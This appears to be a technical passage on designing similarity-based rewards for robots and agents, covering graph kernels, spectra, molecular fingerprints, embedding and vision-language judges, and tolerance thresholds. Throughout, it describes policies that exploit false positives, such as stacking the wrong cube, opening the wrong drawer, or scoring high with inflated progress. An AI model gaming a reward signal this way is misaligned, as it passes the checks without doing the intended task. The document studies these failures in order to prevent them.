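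Weisfeiler-Lehman separates this pair in one round, because the star has a node with four neighbours and the square doesn't. Conversely, the spectrum separates the two ring layouts:

- One ring of six: 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2
- Two rings of three: 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1

Graphs with the same adjacency spectrum have the same number of triangles, as *Enumeration of Cospectral Graphs with Respect to the Average Flow Matrix* (2026) notes. The single ring has no triangles and the two small rings together have two, so the spectra must differ.

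Combining the measures therefore closes both gaps, but the score depends on how they are combined. One way to score spectra is to sum the differences between the sorted eigenvalues, divide by the sum of all their absolute values, and subtract the result from 1. The two small rings then score 0.75. Averaging this with the 1 from Weisfeiler-Lehman gives 0.875, while taking the lower score keeps it at 0.75. Both measures still fail to separate some pairs, such as the Shrikhande graph and the 4 × 4 rook's graph, which both have 16 nodes with six neighbours each.

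The adjacency spectrum also ignores labels, so SWAPPED scores 1.

Spectral collisions may be rare among large graphs. About 80% of graphs with 12 nodes have a spectrum that no other graph shares, according to *Contributions in Algebraic Graph Theory* (2026), and the mathematician Willem Haemers conjectured that almost all large graphs do. The conjecture is still open, but Xiang (2026), in *Almost all graphs are determined by their generalized spectrum*, proved a version that also uses the spectrum of the complement, the graph that has edges exactly where the original has none.

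However, "almost all" here refers to graphs in which each pair of nodes has an even chance of sharing an edge, so each node in a 50-node graph would have about 25 neighbours. Descriptions of scenes usually have far fewer relations, and the laid table's graph is a tree (connected, with no loops). Allen Schwenk proved in 1973 that almost all trees share their spectrum with another graph. Van de Berg and Van Werde (2026), in *Are sparse graphs typically determined by their spectrum?*, extended this to the largest connected part of sparse random graphs. Such graphs usually have a particular nine-node tree attached, and replacing it with a certain other tree leaves the spectrum unchanged. Adding the complement's spectrum doesn't help in graphs this sparse, since a similar swap preserves both.

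### Why no fast measure avoids every collision

Researchers call a kernel complete if it never gives two different graphs the same list. Gärtner, Flach and Wrobel (2003), in *On Graph Kernels*, proved that computing such a kernel is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. The squared distance between two lists is

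$$\lVert \phi(G)-\phi(H) \rVert^2 = k(G,G) - 2\,k(G,H) + k(H,H).$$

With a complete kernel, this is 0 exactly when the graphs are the same, so three evaluations of the kernel settle the question.

Gärtner and colleagues also proved that comparing graphs by the counts of all their subgraphs is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore count only graphlets, subgraphs of typically three to five nodes. Three-node graphlets distinguish the two ring layouts because they include triangles. But one ring of twelve and two rings of six have the same counts for every graphlet of up to five nodes, because graphlets that small can't contain a whole ring of either size.

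Exact tests are often practical for rewards despite these hardness results. *Towards Subgraph Isomorphism Counting with Graph Kernels* (2024) notes that heuristics can decide whether two graphs are the same in most practical cases. Six identical switches allow only 720 pairings, so a program can check them all. A designer can use a fast kernel for partial credit and give the full score only to graphs that pass an exact test.

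### How often collisions occur, and when they matter

The best measurements come from chemistry, where programs compare molecules by fingerprints. One common type, the extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP), updates a number for each atom over several rounds, much as Weisfeiler-Lehman does. It then uses a fixed-length list to record which numbers occur. Different numbers can share a position in the list, so ECFP has more collisions than the full counts would.

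Blake and colleagues computed fingerprints for 10.3 billion molecules. With two rounds, 13.2% of molecules had the same ECFP as some other molecule. Recording stereochemistry, the spatial arrangement of the atoms, reduced this to 2.2%, or 225 million molecules. A variant that starts from coarser atom labels had far more collisions, at 40.5% without stereochemistry and 32.7% with it.

Extra rounds also help. Among 718,067 compounds, *Count your bits* (Huber and Pollmann, 2026) found 64,899 duplicates with three rounds and 21,258 with nine. Counting only the atoms of each element, the chemical version of a label count, gave 617,659 duplicates.

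*MassSpecGym* (2024) describes a similarity of 1 between different molecules as rare, which is true of molecules picked at random. But a designer needs to know whether the agent can produce any molecule that collides with the target. Many of the collisions Blake and colleagues found come from changes chemists make regularly, such as lengthening a carbon chain. Of roughly 40,000 groups of molecules with identical fingerprints, about half varied at least twofold in potency, and more than 5,000 varied more than tenfold. Combining fingerprints didn't remove every collision.

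A collision, like any false match that scores 1, is an exploit only if reaching it takes less effort or risk than reaching the target. A model that writes its own graph can write any colliding graph, but it gains nothing by doing so if the correct graph is just as easy to write.

Fingerprint similarity has served as a training reward since at least 2017, when *Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the coarser variant to steer a model towards the painkiller celecoxib. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) trained a model to read molecules from pictures. Its reward is 0.1 for a valid molecule, up to 0.5 for fingerprint similarity and 0.4 for an exact match, so a collision can earn at most 0.6. On one set of real-world images, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.4%. Versions that replaced the fingerprint with text edit distance or image similarity did about as well.

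Lyu and Ke also report on MolSight, an earlier system whose reward combined fingerprint similarity with a rough score for stereochemistry. Its accuracy on a set of patent images fell from 91.2% to 90.3% during reinforcement learning. Collisions may have contributed, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell.

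## Scoring by learned embeddings

Unlike edit distance, kernels and spectra, a learned embedding doesn't need a target graph or a perceiver that can build another graph from a camera image. The designer supplies a picture of a laid table, or only the sentence "lay the table", and a neural network called an encoder turns it into a list of numbers. The same encoder, or a second one trained alongside it, turns an image or video of what the robot did into another list.

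The reward is usually the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, as with a graph kernel. A kernel's designer knows what each number counts, but an encoder's training determines what its numbers represent and how much each difference matters.

Suppose the encoder gives the laid table the embedding (3, 3, 1), where the last number happens to reflect the water in the cup, and gives EMPTY CUP (3, 3, 0). EMPTY CUP then scores 0.97, slightly more than under edit distance. If the 1 were a 3, EMPTY CUP would score 0.82. If the encoder ignored water, the two tables would have the same embedding and EMPTY CUP would score 1.

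Encoders are often trained to ignore some differences between pictures. In one common method, the encoder receives altered copies of a picture (cropped, recoloured or mirrored) and learns to give them all nearly the same embedding. This suits object recognition, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. But SWAPPED is almost the mirror image of a correctly laid table, so training on mirrored copies pushes its score towards 1.

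Other encoders learn to compare images with text. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares several that learn from videos of people doing things, each with a short description. One of them, LIV, learns to score a description as more similar to the last frame of its own video than to the last frames of other videos. If few of the other videos show the same objects in a wrong arrangement, LIV can do this by recognising the objects, and training does little to make it represent which side the fork is on.

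Zhang and colleagues object that videos often stop early or run on past the action, so the last frame may not show the goal. Their method trains the encoder so that frames further apart in time differ more in their similarity to the description, which makes the score change in step with the action. However, the training objective uses only the size of these differences and would be the same if the video ran backwards, so it doesn't determine whether the score should rise or fall as a drawer opens.

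### Order, negation and completeness

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2024) is the founding study of these errors. Its encoders, CLIP (2021) and a video version called X-CLIP (2022), are now outdated, but its tests are still a good guide to what a similarity score can miss.

Huang and colleagues adapted the encoders to three games using examples of expert play. They then took matching pairs of a trajectory (a recording of what the agent did) and an instruction, and spoiled one half of each pair in several ways:

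- They played the trajectory backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order in only one of the two.
- They joined two instructions but kept only the first trajectory.

The scores stayed high, even though the adaptation had included similar spoiled pairs as counterexamples. A kernel that counts only labels has the same weakness. (One further test is less convincing. It pairs a trajectory that completes two tasks with an instruction for the first task only, and a high score seems right there.)

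Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that should turn off a machine before doing maintenance on it. If the encoder ignores order, a robot that does the maintenance first scores about as well. A designer who notices spills might add "do not spill the water" to the instruction, but an encoder that ignores negation could then give higher scores to tables with spilled water, because the instruction now mentions spilling.

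### Agents trained on similarity

The three games were *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old platform game; a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in several rooms in the right order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Huang and colleagues wrote a walkthrough for each and split it into instructions. The agent received the game's own reward and, as an extra reward, the similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction. One version, Pixl2R, compared only the latest frame with the instruction, while the other, ELLM-, compared a stretch of recent behaviour.

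The reward switched to the next instruction once the agent had collected 2 points for the current one. An agent could therefore reach the next instruction without completing the current one, by spending four steps in states with a similarity of 0.5.

The scores below combine the success rates on each game's subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
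| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Averaged over the games, Pixl2R did 49% worse and ELLM- 41% worse than a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which uses no instructions. Both did worse than the game reward alone in every game, though the differences were small in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, agents received similarity rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

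An encoder can reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction (a false positive) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). To compare the harm from each, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a program that read the game's true state, then added errors. One version withheld the reward for a share of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of a set of wrong locations, which covered the same share of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. Huang and colleagues suggest that one false positive can draw the agent towards others, so the errors accumulate. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since 10% of a map contains many more locations than 10% of the subgoals.

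A second experiment, in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, is more informative. Every agent had a novelty bonus, and agents with only that bonus always found the exit. Adding an accurate reward for following instructions kept success at 100% and made learning slightly faster. When agents also got a small reward for being near a target, success fell to 73.3%. When they were rewarded for completing instructions in any order, success fell to 16.7%, because they kept trying to follow the last instruction, to walk to the door, without first getting the key.

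An agent that completed every instruction would still have earned the most, so this was not an exploit under the earlier inequality. The agents got stuck before finding the better behaviour. A designer who checks only that the right behaviour has the highest total reward would miss this problem.

### Paying once

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information). It pays only once per instruction, when the similarity reaches a threshold $\hat q$ that they calibrate so that about 90% of correct examples pass. It also pays less for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often:

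$$R = \max\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - f,\; 0\bigr).$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction met the threshold. If "climb the ladder" met it at 30% of those steps, fulfilling the instruction now earns 0.7. Because the reward is given only once, the agent gains nothing by staying in a state that looks roughly right. Subtracting $f$ lowers the reward for instructions that the encoder mistakenly matches to ordinary behaviour.

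In Minigrid, BiMI raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5 and ELLM-'s from 19.4 to 33.6. Both remained well below the novelty bonus alone, which scored 55.5. Combining Pixl2R and BiMI with the novelty bonus scored 57.7, but the reported spread was ±2.15, so the lead over the bonus alone may be noise. The gain was clearer in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the combination scored 0.267 and the bonus alone scored 0.174.

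In Crafter, the combination scored 11.0, compared with 16.8 for training without any embedding reward. Agents in Crafter have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for instructions that they fulfil often. With Pixl2R, the single reward without the deduction scored 10.7, and adding the deduction lowered this to 7.95. The walkthrough was also a poor fit, since it didn't cover events such as a zombie attack, so the encoder is not the only possible cause of the low scores.

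Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of very hard games with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that partial credit can sometimes help exploration.

### When success lowers the similarity

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding reward on a simulated robot whose task was to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. The reward was the cosine similarity between LIV's embeddings of the final image and the instruction. The researchers kept the robot's controller, which turns random noise into movements, fixed. They trained only a small selector that picks one of 24 preset noise inputs, so the policy had few options to explore.

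The table adds up four training runs, with 256 test trials in total for each reward.

| Training | Mean cosine similarity | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.170 | 81 | 72 |
| On LIV's similarity | −0.163 | 16 | 177 |
| On true completion | −0.177 | 226 | 17 |

Training on similarity raised the similarity and lowered success in all four runs. Training on true completion raised success and lowered the similarity, so the best policies had the lowest scores. Rescaling the reward or training for longer wouldn't help, because the score ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. The highest and lowest average scores differed by only 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that was enough to teach the robot to stack the wrong cube. These results come from one 2023 encoder on one simulated task.

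### Asking a model instead

Many newer systems show a video to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot has finished the task, or how far it has got. The model still bases its answer on learned embeddings of the frames, although that answer is not a cosine similarity. False positives remain common.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg. At every step, a Qwen3-VL model classified the task as complete or incomplete, and the robot received a reward each time the model classified it as complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

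Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training begins. They cut a few demonstrations into clips that stop at different moments, so the right answer is known for every clip. A second model sees a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The search keeps it if it improves

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that get a no and TPR the share of finished clips that get a yes. An instruction that always produces a no scores 1, and a perfect one scores 1.01. Because searches tend to get stuck at "always no", Gumbsch and colleagues run ten for each task and keep the best result.

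| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut on square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The first row suggests that false positives were only part of the problem with the nut task. With the original instruction, the model accepted unfinished clips more often than finished ones, so a robot that completed the task could have earned less reward than one that did not.

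The new instructions are more specific. For example, the one for the can requires the can to sit stably in its compartment after the gripper lets go. Another describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it that way. In the main experiments, where the model judged each episode only at the end, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. A real robot that learned to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained on a hand-written test of the lid's position.

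The zeros in the table warrant some caution because they come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search. All three also end in success, so the unfinished clips show a robot on its way to the goal, not a wrong result that looks finished, such as a nut balanced against the peg.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this gap matters. Robots learned 40 tasks from scratch with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 providing the estimates, they reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on only five, though both were strong models at the time. In most failures, predicted progress was high while true progress was low. Schroeder and colleagues trained their own model on both expert videos and videos with deliberate mistakes, and robots using it reached 50% on 24 tasks. When the training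 data included only expert videos and reversed clips, gaming increased substantially, because the model gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal.

Other work on robot rewards reports similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel at the end. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave this 5 out of 5. *VLAW* (2026) found that a yes-or-no judge gave too many false positives, and got far fewer by accepting a yes only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrased instructions produced contradictory rewards for the same behaviour.

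False positives can become more common even as a robot gets better at its task. Luo and colleagues used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one rose by 10.9 points. With true completion as the reward, the changes were 13.9 and 1.6 points. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training. RoboReward's model had a similar effect in simulation.

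Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to openings of the wrong drawer and 0.32 to all attempts together. Its scores therefore distinguished opening a drawer from achieving nothing, but barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. *Robometer* (2026) shows examples of predicted progress staying low while a robot smoothly does the wrong thing, but a few examples can't establish how often this happens. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that better performance doesn't by itself show that a reward measures progress faithfully, so a rising success rate isn't enough evidence either.

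Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in the simulator, then rendered and scored new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no extra reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also opened the wrong drawer less often on the real robot (10.8% of trials).

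### When an embedding is worth using

An embedding saves the designer from building a graph. It may also respond to things the graph leaves out, such as a jug in the way or a badly cracked plate, though a small crack may hardly change the embedding.

An embedding reward can also help while a policy is weak and its errors are large. In the Visual-ERM experiments, an embedding reward improved a model's chart code, although the same kind of reward made table parsing worse. Huang and colleagues note that earlier embedding rewards had worked on single subtasks of *Montezuma's Revenge* and in a simplified version of Crafter, where false positives had less time to accumulate.

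The evidence from robots is less encouraging. When Schroeder and colleagues tested LIV as a reward for robots starting from random behaviour, the robots had almost no success. In the cube task, Luo and colleagues also tried multiplying LIV's similarity by the output of a classifier trained to recognise success. This produced 224 correct stacks in 256 trials, but the classifier alone produced 225. The classifier had learned from 2,536 labelled examples, and embedding rewards are supposed to avoid that kind of work.

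## Setting tolerances and thresholds

Whichever similarity measure designers use, they have to decide how close a match must be for labels (whether a glass counts as a cup), positions and the total score. A reward with no tolerance would reject well-set tables whenever the detector made a small mistake. But a policy can use tolerance meant for accidental errors to save effort.

### Labels

An object detector may label the same object a cup in one frame and a mug in the next, though either works for drinking. Under exact matching, "mug" in place of "cup" leaves two of the laid table's five relations unmatched, so a correctly laid table gets a recall of 0.6.

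One remedy is to accept any label whose embedding is similar enough to the target's. But two words can have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences, even if the objects they name have different uses. "Fork" and "knife" are probably such a pair, and if the matcher accepts one for the other, SWAPPED scores 1. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but lead to very different states.

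A hand-written list of substitutes is safer, as long as it accounts for the object's role. A glass can replace a cup for water, but perhaps not for boiling tea. An egg cup can't replace either, even though its name contains "cup".

In *ERA* (2026), a system for robots that search for a named object, the robot may stop only if the detector scores the wanted category at least as high as every similar category. This rule allows for an uncertain detection but not for a different object. For example, a "cup" score of 0.4 would pass if the highest-scoring similar category were "glass" at 0.3, but not if it were "egg cup" at 0.5.

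Loose matching may be riskier for relations than for objects. When Chen and colleagues loosened only R1-SGG's label matching, mean recall for relations fell by about a sixth, but the model's object detection score hardly changed (19.5 with exact matching and 19.9 with looser matching).

Strict labels may also do less harm than expected. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) trained models to click on the right element of a screen. In 313 of 1,589 training items, at least one other element would have had the same effect as the target. Yet rewarding only clicks on the target worked about as well as rewarding clicks on any equivalent element. Single runs differed by about 1.4 points, but which reward did better changed with the random seed.

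In that experiment, every item still had one right answer under the strict reward. But if the target requires a cup and the cupboard contains only glasses, the robot can't earn the full reward legitimately, and its best remaining option may be an exploit.

### Positions

A common test for position, which R1-SGG's strict reward also uses, is that two boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. If two equal boxes differ by a sideways shift of a fraction $s$ of their width, then

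$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-s}{1+s},$$

which stays above 0.5 until $s$ reaches one third. A plate 27 cm wide can therefore be almost 9 cm out of place, while a fork 3 cm wide can be only 1 cm too far to the side. The test is most lenient for the largest objects, whether or not that suits the guest. It also tolerates errors of size. A 20 cm side plate in the middle of the space for a 27 cm dinner plate has an IoU of 0.55 and passes.

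Robot benchmarks usually count a goal as reached when the robot gets within a fixed distance of it. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated tasks that researchers still use. A robot arm succeeds if it brings an object within 5 cm of the goal. A robot hand has to turn a block to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target orientation and, in the fullest version, also keep it within 1 cm of the target position. For a pen, the position tolerance is 5 cm, and the task ignores rotation about the pen's long axis, which is harmless for most uses of a pen.

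Other radii are much larger. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses 0.5 m for an ant-like robot in one maze and 2 m for a simpler agent in another. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) counts a search as successful if the agent ends within 1 m of the object. These radii are conventions for comparing algorithms, so a designer shouldn't copy them into a reward without checking how much precision the true goal requires. When a robot sets a table, for example, even a 5 cm error could put the fork on the plate.

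The code's distance calculation is also worth checking. *GCHR* (2025) gives the arm's tolerance as 0.05, but its published formula compares this number with the squared distance. If distances are in metres, that would allow an error of $\sqrt{0.05}$ m, or about 22 cm, instead of 5 cm. This is probably a slip in notation, but the same slip in a reward function would more than quadruple the tolerance.

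The perceiver's error also adds to the tolerance. If the camera can be off by 1 cm and the matcher accepts 5 cm, the object may be 6 cm away, so a designer who needs the object within 5 cm should set the tolerance to 4 cm. *ERA* similarly requires the robot to get closer when the estimate of the object's location is less certain.

### Stopping at the edge

In Plappert and colleagues' tasks, the agent receives −1 for each step outside the tolerance and 0 for each step inside it. It therefore gets the same reward when an object is 4.9 cm from its goal as when the object is exactly on it.

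A policy has a reason to move further inside the goal boundary if the episode continues after arrival, because a slight shake of the arm may push an object near the edge back out and lose reward. If the episode ends on arrival, that reason disappears. The reaching task in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) ends when the arm comes within 3 cm of the target, and the policy receives a one-time bonus. *AnyBody* (2025) uses both rules. Its pushing task ends as soon as the object crosses the goal boundary, but its reaching task runs for a fixed time, because an arm is often still moving when it arrives and might touch the target only briefly.

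An agent that reaches its target at speed can have trouble staying there, and requiring it to arrive slowly can work better than rewarding it for staying. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip into a target. One reward gave 1 for every step inside the target. A second gave −1 for every step until the fingertip was inside and almost still, at which point the episode ended. Policies trained on the first reward struggled to bring the fingertip to near rest. On the easier target, they took 49.6 steps to arrive and then spent 4,033 of 5,000 steps inside, while policies trained on the second reward took 18.5 steps to arrive and spent 4,492 inside.

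Few studies directly measure where trained policies stop within a tolerance. The clearest argument that they settle at the edge comes from *UI-AGILE* (2025), which trains models to click on screen elements. It argues that a reward of 1 anywhere inside an element's box teaches a model the element's boundaries instead of its centre, so it bases the reward on distance from the centre. *GUI-C²* (2026) combines the two approaches, giving 0.6 for hitting the box and up to 0.4 for closeness to the centre.

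Replacing hit-or-miss rewards with graded ones has done little to improve click accuracy. In *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), a reward that rose towards the centre of the target led to slightly lower accuracy than a hit-or-miss reward. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that the two kinds of reward performed similarly. These results suggest that hit-or-miss training does not push most clicks to the target's edge, where small errors would make many of them miss and a graded reward should help more.

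The choice of what to measure may matter more than the threshold. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports 79.9% accuracy when the model had to draw a box with an IoU above 0.5, and 82.7% when it had to click within 80 pixels of the element's centre. Some of the difference may come from the switch from boxes to points. The paper recommends rewarding any click inside the element's box, because a click works if it lands there.

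Navigation results also show no sign of stops crowding at the edge of the success radius. The agent in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal. In unfamiliar buildings, 55.6% of its stops were within 3 m and 36.4% were within 1.5 m. About two thirds of the successful stops were therefore in the inner half of the radius, compared with a quarter if they had been spread evenly over the disc. However, the training labels marked stopping as correct only within 2 m, so these figures don't show where an agent trained on the full 3 m would stop. Training on a tighter tolerance than the true goal requires is still a sensible precaution.

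A graded reward has no edge, but it can flatten out far from the goal. *FIRE-VLA* (2026), which trains driving models, uses

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^2},$$

where $e^2$ is the average squared distance between the planned and the correct positions. If distances are in metres, an error of 10 m scores 0.0099 and an error of 100 m scores 0.0001, so making a large error ten times larger lowers the reward by less than 0.01. Cutting a 1 m error to 0.9 m raises it by 0.05. *FIRE-VLA* reports that this flattening allowed a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to combine a higher average reward with more extreme errors.

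### Small errors that add up

Suppose the target is a row of ten blocks, and each block after the first must be within 1 cm of its proper place relative to the block before it. Every block can meet this requirement while the last one is 9 cm out of place, because the errors can all go in the same direction. Being close enough is not transitive, since A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C.

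If placing each block slightly short saves a little effort, training can push all nine errors in that direction, so they add up. Random errors would partly cancel. If each were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 cm, the last block would typically be about 1.7 cm out of place.

Measuring every block from one fixed point keeps each within 1 cm of its place, so the spacing between neighbours is off by at most 2 cm. If the spacing matters more, the designer can keep the relative positions and add a relation between the first block and the last.

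Approximations in labels can compound in the same way. If the detector reports a small vase as a glass and the matcher accepts a glass as a cup, the vase counts as a cup and the guest drinks from it.

A loose tolerance at one step of a task can also prevent an agent from completing the next. In *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022) describe a car that has to pass through a series of positions in a maze. It can reach each position facing any direction, so it may arrive facing a wall and be unable to reach the next position without a collision.

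Their method, DCIL-II, lets the episode continue after each intermediate goal, so later rewards affect how the car arrives. If $\gamma$ is the discount and $V$ is the expected reward from then on, reaching a goal is worth $1 + \gamma V$. With one goal left, arriving headed in a good direction is worth almost 2, and arriving headed for the wall is worth 1. The tolerance stays the same, but the policy earns more reward by avoiding the bad part of it. This works only if a later reward depends on the error, so it wouldn't help with the cracked plate.

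### Pass marks on the total score

Suppose a table passes if its edit-distance similarity, with unit costs, is at least 0.95. EMPTY CUP scores 0.952 and passes.

The same pass mark allows more errors as the target grows. If the target has $N$ objects and relations in total and the table lacks $k$ of the relations, the table passes when

$$1 - \frac{k}{2N-k} \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k \le \frac{0.1N}{1.05} \approx 0.095N .$$

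For one place setting, $N$ is 11 and the table can pass with one relation missing. For ten settings, $N$ is 110 and it can pass with ten missing. The robot could leave all ten cups empty, or lay eight places properly and leave two guests with an unarranged heap, since each unlaid place lacks five relations. It could also swap the fork and knife for five of the guests. To reject a table with a single missing relation, the pass mark has to be above 0.952 for one guest and above 0.995 for ten.

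A limit on the number of errors doesn't loosen in this way. Another option is to score each place separately and require all ten to pass. This prevents the robot from neglecting two guests, but with a threshold of 0.95 it can still leave every cup empty.

Judges that watch an agent work can also become more lenient as tasks get longer, though for a different reason. *OSReward* (2026) tested a model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 on tasks of more than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that the whole task was done.

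### Required conditions

A pass mark on the total also lets the agent choose which relation to skip. The designer may have allowed one missing relation because the detector sometimes overlooks a fork, but the agent will skip whichever relation takes the most effort or risk. For the laid table, that is the one involving the water.

The alternative is to require every relation. Suppose the detector overlooks each relation 2% of the time, independently, and never reports one that isn't there. The chance of passing is then:

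| Rule | Correct table | EMPTY CUP |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.95 | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| All five relations required | 90.4% | 0% |
| All five required, each by a majority of three readings | 99.4% | 0% |

Suppose a table earns a reward of 1 for passing, and a spill ruins it. Under the pass mark, pouring is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 92.6% of the time. With required relations, pouring is always worthwhile, but a single reading rejects almost 10% of correct tables. For ten guests, a single reading of all fifty relations would reject 64% of correct tables.

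Taking three readings nearly solves this, and even the table for ten would pass 94% of the time. The tolerance now allows for measurement errors but not omissions. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a camera that can't see water in a clear glass will probably miss it in all three readings.

Evaluations of object search already use required conditions. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) counts a search as successful only if it meets every condition on a list. The agent must deliberately stop, for example, so passing the object by chance doesn't count. The stopping rule in *ERA* requires the robot to be less than 1.05 m from the surface of the right object, and also sets conditions on geometry and viewpoints. Because these conditions aren't combined into a single total, the robot can tell which geometry or viewpoint condition failed and move sideways, forward or backward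 accordingly.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by requiring water in the cup and setting a pass mark for the rest. This is safe only if the guest would accept every combination of errors that the pass mark allows.

### Calibrating a threshold on known successes

A designer can also derive a threshold from examples. Huang and colleagues calibrate the threshold of their one-time reward with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from the ranking of known scores. The designer collects $n$ correctly laid tables, computes their scores, and chooses the share $\alpha$ of true successes that the matcher may reject. One standard version sets the threshold at the $k$th lowest score, where

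$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 tables and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score.

This works because a new correct table from the same source as the 19 is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It can score below the threshold only if it is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of at most 2/20, or 10%. This holds however the scores are distributed. With eight or fewer examples, though, $k$ is 0, and the only threshold that guarantees 90% acceptance is one that accepts everything.

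The guarantee covers only true successes, because the calculation leaves out failures. If the second-lowest of the 19 scores is 0.94, EMPTY CUP passes, and so does every other false match above 0.94 that the agent finds in training. The method chooses about the highest threshold that keeps the guarantee, and Huang and colleagues describe it as also minimising false positives, but many false matches can still score above that threshold.

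Even for true successes, the guarantee holds only on average. If one table in ten has a dark cloth that lowers its score, the matcher could reject all of those tables and still accept 90% overall. The guarantee also assumes that new successes resemble the examples, but a trained policy may lay a table correctly in a way no expert did.

Choosing a larger $\alpha$ makes the threshold stricter. Huang and colleagues argue for erring on the strict side. In their theoretical analysis, false positives can raise the upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one, while false negatives leave it unchanged. A higher bound doesn't prove that a policy will do worse, but their experiments with deliberately added errors also suggest that false positives do more harm.

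Pixl2R's score in Minigrid rose from 12.4 to 31.2 when it used the calibrated threshold to give a one-time reward, without the deduction for frequent matches. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score fell slightly, from 0.142 to 0.137. The one-time reward also stopped agents from collecting the same reward repeatedly, so the Minigrid gain can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

### The price of a stricter threshold

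*VLAW*, from February 2026, shows what a stricter threshold gains and loses. It trains a real robot on tasks such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle. A learned simulator generates videos of further attempts, a vision-language model judges which attempts succeeded, and the robot's policy learns to imitate the successful ones. The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand and used them to compare the judge's plain yes or no with a stricter rule, which counts an attempt as a success only if the judge's probability of "yes" is above 0.8.

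| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Share of accepted attempts that were failures | 35% | 17% |

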